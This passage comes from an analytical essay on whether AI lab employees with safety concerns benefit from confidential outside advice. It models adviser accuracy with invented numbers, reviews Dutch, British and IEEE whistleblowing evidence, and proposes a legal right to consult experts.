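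Without advice, a cautious employee, who speaks up only if a concern is more than 50% likely to be real, would stay silent on all 100 concerns. An outspoken employee, who speaks up at anything above 20%, would raise all 100. With advice, both raise the same 38 concerns, of which 24 are real and 14 are false alarms.

| Who decides | Real dangers raised | Real dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
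| Cautious employees, alone | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Outspoken employees, alone | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Half of each, alone | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| Any of these, with the adviser | 24 | 6 | 14 |

Advice therefore leads a cautious employee to miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and it has the opposite effect on an outspoken one. The usual claim that advice reduces both mistakes is too simple, because it holds only across a workforce that includes both kinds of people.

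An adviser who is right only 60% of the time doesn't change what either employee does. A "serious" verdict raises the probability of a real danger to just 39%, so the cautious employee still says nothing, and a "not serious" verdict lowers it only to 22%, so the outspoken one still speaks. If the adviser is right with probability *a* about both kinds of concern, they call 30*a* real dangers and 70(1 − *a*) unfounded concerns serious. The cautious employee needs the first number to be larger, which requires an adviser who is right more than 70% of the time.

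Anonymous advice is limited because the safest questions are general. An engineer who can't mention that the lab ran a test five times may get good advice for a different situation. Engineers can also misread their own logs. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time when the description is accurate, but one description in four is wrong and reverses the verdict. The adviser is then right only 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), which is too low to rely on. Physics Today's *Ethics concerns draw many questions, some answers* describes an ethics advice service for scientists and engineers that has a similar limit. The service refuses to issue judgments against anyone because it has no resources to investigate.

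On the other hand, good advisers can give a verdict and also tell the engineer what would make a single published result misleading, so that the engineer can check the logs for it. An employee who knows what to look for may settle the matter without anyone else's opinion, and the arithmetic doesn't include this benefit.

### How common and how grave the dangers are

Nobody knows what share of lab employees' concerns are real. The closest available figure comes from the Netherlands, where the Whistleblowers Authority received 697 requests for advice in 2025 and classified 41 of them, about 6%, as whistleblower cases (Rooijendijk, 2026, *The State of the Whistleblower Protection Act in the Netherlands*). If only 6% of concerns at a lab were real, a "serious" verdict from the adviser who is right 80% of the time would raise the probability that a concern is real to only 20%.

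But the Dutch figure reflects a legal classification and doesn't measure how many people were right. Many of the other requests concerned intimidation or abuse of power, which may well have happened but did not meet the law's "public interest" test. Lab employees who ask about a safety test may be right much more than 6% of the time.

The 50% threshold is also hard to defend for the worst dangers, because it treats a false alarm as just as bad as a missed danger. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an employee should speak up whenever the probability that the danger is real is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Even after the adviser says "not serious", that probability is still 10%. So if a concern is grave enough, an adviser of this quality shouldn't talk anyone out of raising it.

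The employee still has to decide where to raise the concern. Vandekerckhove and Phillips criticise earlier research for treating whistleblowing mainly as a single rational decision, and the example above has the same fault. A 10% chance of a grave danger may easily justify talking to a manager, but few people would leak a document over it. Advice is therefore probably most useful before steps the employee can't undo.

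### What research in other fields shows

There appears to be no published research on whether advice improves the decisions of AI lab employees. Other fields have had advice services for decades, but the available studies of them weren't designed to answer this question.

Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich's *Whistleblowing* analysed 1,000 calls to a British advice line, made between August 2009 and December 2010. Of the callers, 868 had already raised their concern at least once, and these are the cases that Vandekerckhove and Phillips traced. The other 132 only intended to raise theirs. Most callers had therefore raised their concern before they asked for advice, but 91% of first attempts were inside the organisation, so many still called before any outside disclosure.

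The charity learned the final outcome in only 62 cases. Where it had the information, 54% of callers said the wrongdoing had eventually stopped, and 85% were still struggling, for example because they had lost their job or were still being treated badly. These figures can't show what the advice changed, because they include no comparison with people who never called, and those who reported back may not be typical.

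The Dutch evidence has similar limits. Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2026), the Whistleblowers Authority, reports that nine in ten whistleblowers said their employer had harmed them in some way after they made a report. People who are already in trouble have the most reason to contact the Authority, so this figure doesn't mean its advice fails.

A consultancy has also evaluated the free legal help and emotional support that the authority can refer people to. The Dutch interior minister, Heerma (2026), reports in a letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief evaluatierapporten ondersteuning klokkenluiders*, that users rated both services positively and found that the support helped them continue with their reports. Continuing is a good result only if the concern is sound, and the letter gives no information on that. Some users had hoped that the lawyers would do more to investigate the wrongdoing itself.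 An engineer at a lab who wants to know whether a model is dangerous might be similarly disappointed.

The nearest precedent for advising technical staff is an ethics hotline run by the IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. It opened in 1996, gave advice and referred some engineers for further support, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*. One caller had found a misplaced valve in a respirator that could expose infants to dangerously high lung pressure. Another worked on patient-monitoring software for an intensive care unit, and the software team was behind schedule and planned to catch up by testing less. Employees at AI labs have described similar pressure before launches.

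Volunteers from the IEEE's ethics committee answered most of the hotline's difficult questions, generally within a few days. The committee's chair, Stephen Unger, believed that the hotline's suggestions had led to satisfactory results in several cases. But Unger (1999) acknowledges in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases* that the committee did not carefully investigate most of the cases and does not know how most of them ended. The IEEE closed the hotline after a year because its lawyers feared lawsuits, which left little time to learn whether the advice helped.

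Researchers could study lab employees' decisions without waiting for real dangers. They could give volunteers from several labs the same fictional test logs, let half of them consult an adviser, and compare their decisions with answers fixed in advance. The study wouldn't reproduce the fear of losing a job, but it would show how often advisers are right when they receive only general questions.

### Delay and leaks

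Advice from AIWI's Third Opinion may take several weeks. If a quarter of the 24 real concerns become pointless to raise during that wait, the cautious employee still raises 18 in time, which is better than none. The outspoken employee would have raised all 30 immediately, so consulting first now means 12 fewer timely warnings instead of six.

Employees can limit the damage from delay by setting a deadline before they ask for advice, and reporting without an answer if it passes. Someone who believes people are in immediate danger should report before seeking advice. The IEEE's volunteers usually replied within days, so advice doesn't have to take several weeks, though answering one or two questions a week is easier than arranging a panel of AI experts.

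The risk of a leak is harder to reduce without making the advice worse. For example, describing the engineer's five test runs might raise the adviser's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but it would also reveal a lab secret to an outsider. The claim that advice is useful and has few downsides is most convincing for questions that need little context, such as whether an exit agreement is normal.

Professional bodies' experience with legal risk is somewhat reassuring. When the IEEE's lawyers raised the possibility of lawsuits, Unger asked other organisations what they had experienced. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told him its ethics hotline took more than 7,000 calls a year and had never led to a lawsuit against it. However, Unger was defending his own hotline, and an absence of lawsuits doesn't prove an absence of leaks. An accountant's question about professional rules is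 also less valuable to a competitor than the design of an unreleased model.

### Advisers who agree too easily, or discourage too much

An employee who can choose their own experts will probably choose people they already agree with. If those experts all think that labs are reckless, or all think that fears about AI are exaggerated, consulting more of them makes the employee more confident but provides little new information.

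With the invented numbers, two advisers who are each right 80% of the time raise the probability to 87% if they reach their opinions independently and both say "serious". If the second always agrees with the first, the probability stays at 63%, but the employee may feel as sure as if it were 87%. Even weak advice can be useful if the advisers are independent. Three who are each right only 60% of the time would raise the probability to 59% if all of them said "serious", which is enough to persuade the cautious employee.

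A good service would therefore look for experts who disagree about AI risk in general and ask each of them separately. Third Opinion can hold a Delphi round, in which experts first answer independently and may revise their answers after seeing the others'. The experts' reasons also matter, because the employee learns more if a sceptic and a pessimist both point to the same missing test than if two people share a general worry.

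Advice can also stop people from making reports they should make. In the numerical example, the outspoken employee drops six real concerns because the adviser was wrong. Unger writes that the IEEE's volunteers sometimes discouraged engineers who seemed to have been badly treated, because a case would be very hard to make. They told these engineers that they would probably be better off dropping the matter and finding another job.

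That may have been sound career advice, but it didn't make any product safer. Lawyers have the same difficulty, because their duty is to protect the client and silence is often the safest course. Employees should therefore get separate answers on whether the danger is real and how reporting it would affect them, because an adviser who says "I wouldn't report this" could be answering either question.

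Honest advice about retaliation will still deter some people from reporting. But letting them discover the risks only after they have reported would be unfair to them. Withholding the advice may also do little for safety, since someone who has prepared for a dispute is probably better able to see it through.

### What the company stands to lose

Labs have a legitimate interest in knowing where their secrets go. If employees routinely ask anonymous outsiders for advice, a company can't check what their questions contained. Leak inquiries also become harder when many people have been in contact with outside researchers, and innocent employees may come under suspicion. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say this happened to them.

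The reply is fairly strong for general questions. The company loses nothing it was entitled to protect, and the employee becomes less likely to raise a false alarm. An employee with nowhere to ask might go to a journalist, partly to find out whether the worry is justified, and the company would then lose much more.

The reply is weaker once the question includes confidential facts. The lab then bears a risk so that someone outside can check its work, and it may reasonably ask why it should trust an expert it has never met. Binding the expert to secrecy helps, but a promise to AIWI reassures the lab less than a legal duty would. The case for sharing such facts depends on how much they improve the advice and whether someone else could provide it with less risk.

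### Ombudsmen, authorities and evaluators

An internal ombudsman, an official who hears concerns in confidence and ideally answers to the board instead of management, could read the test logs without any secret leaving the lab. Ganz and Koch recommend this kind of independence for internal reporting channels and describe governance by the board as best practice. But the company pays the ombudsman, who might be reluctant to call any concern serious.

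Such an adviser could still be useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ombudsman calls only 40% of real dangers serious but correctly dismisses 95% of unfounded concerns. They would say "serious" about 12 real dangers and an average of 3.5 unfounded concerns, so that verdict would be right 77% of the time. A "not serious" verdict would still leave a 21% chance of a real danger. An employee should take a warning from a company-friendly adviser very seriously, and get a second opinion if the adviser is reassuring.

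In the British advice-line study, some callers used specialist channels, which include compliance teams, auditors, hotlines and professional bodies. These callers were dismissed or formally punished less often than those who went to other recipients, but they faced more informal reprisals and had resources blocked more often. At an AI lab, computing power is probably the resource a manager could most easily block.

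The study found a similar pattern among people who went straight to a regulator, with less dismissal and more informal reprisal. Only 57 of 849 first attempts were to anyone outside the organisation or a union, so this result depends on few people. Unlike an adviser, an authority may be able to demand the logs, which is a large advantage. But California's authorities may lack staff who can interpret them, so an employee may do better to get technical advice first, unless the danger is urgent or the lab may be destroying evidence.

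The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority separates its advisers from its investigators. Under the *Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act*, the advisers can't pass information from a request for advice to the investigators unless the employee agrees in writing. An American AI regulator could copy this arrangement and add technical experts. This would probably be the best alternative to private advice for anyone willing to trust the government.

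External evaluators might be even better advisers if employees could contact them freely. They already understand how labs test models, and some can see confidential material under contract, so the engineer could ask about the actual five runs. But evaluators depend on labs for access, and OpenAI's current terms with Apollo don't allow free contact. Koch and two co-authors argue that under voluntary arrangements a lab shares only what it wants. The lab may also narrow an evaluator's access later, so an employee can't safely rely on it.

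### What a right to consult would have to specify

A legally protected right to consult would let employees ask more precise questions without needing the lab's permission. In the invented example, the right's value comes from raising the accuracy of advice from 60%, at which it changes nothing, to 80%. The recommendations by Ganz and Koch don't include such a right, although Koch runs the best-known advice service. They leave out protection for public disclosures because it would be unprecedented in the United States, and a right to show secrets to a private expert might meet the same objection.

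The law would first have to define who may advise. Lawyers are an easy choice because they already have a professional duty of confidentiality. A public body could keep a register of technical experts who have agreed to a similar legal duty and have no job at, or shares in, a competing lab. The lab shouldn't control the register, but it could object to someone with a conflict of interest. The register would also need people with different views about AI risk, or it would recreate the problem of advisers who always agree.

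The employee would need a low threshold for using the right. A law that required reasonable cause to believe in a danger would exclude many of the people it was meant to help, because they consult an expert to find out whether they have reasonable cause. Good faith would be a better test. In return, the law could limit what employees may share, for example like this:

| What the employee wants to share | Who could receive it |
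|---|---|
| A general question with no confidential facts | Anyone |
| The facts needed to judge the concern, such as the number of test runs and the published result | A lawyer or a registered expert |
| Extracts from a test log | A registered expert, on a secure system that prevents copying |
| Model weights, source code or details that would help someone build a weapon | No private adviser. The employee could take the concern to an authority |

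Under these rules, the engineer could tell an expert that the lab tested its model on biological weapons five times and published only the best result. The expert wouldn't need to know the model's design or the test questions. If the expert's answer depended on those details, the expert could recommend going to an authority.

Liability for leaks is probably the hardest part. If an expert later talks to a competitor, the expert should be liable, not an employee who followed the rules. An employee who sends prohibited files should still be liable for doing so. The law would also have to set the burden of proof. Under the *Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act*, anyone who tries to hold a whistleblower liable for breaking confidentiality must prove that the whistleblower failed to meet the law's conditions. A similar rule would stop a lab from suing every employee who consulted an expert and making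 each of them prove that they had been careful.

Few experts would join the register if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. According to Unger, insurers offered in 1998 to cover the IEEE's hotline for about $5,000 a year per $1 million of liability, but the hotline didn't normally handle secrets worth billions of dollars. A law could cap damages for accidental leaks and leave experts fully liable for deliberate ones, but labs would then bear part of the loss from accidental leaks. Governments could share that loss by providing the insurance.

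Experts would also need protection from retaliation, especially if they work for organisations that test a lab's models. The Dutch law also protects "facilitators", who can be individuals or organisations, and it counts ending a service contract early as harm. An evaluator that lost a contract after advising a whistleblower might therefore have a claim in the Netherlands, if its advice met the law's definition.

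Dutch law provides for confidential advice and requires people involved in reporting or investigating a suspected abuse to keep confidential information secret, including trade secrets. But its main protections against retaliation and liability apply to people who report or publicly disclose an abuse. An employee who shows an expert a confidential test result, learns that it is harmless and drops the matter has made no report, and so may have less protection than someone who went ahead. A new right should avoid this gap by protecting the consultation itself, whatever the employee decides afterwards.
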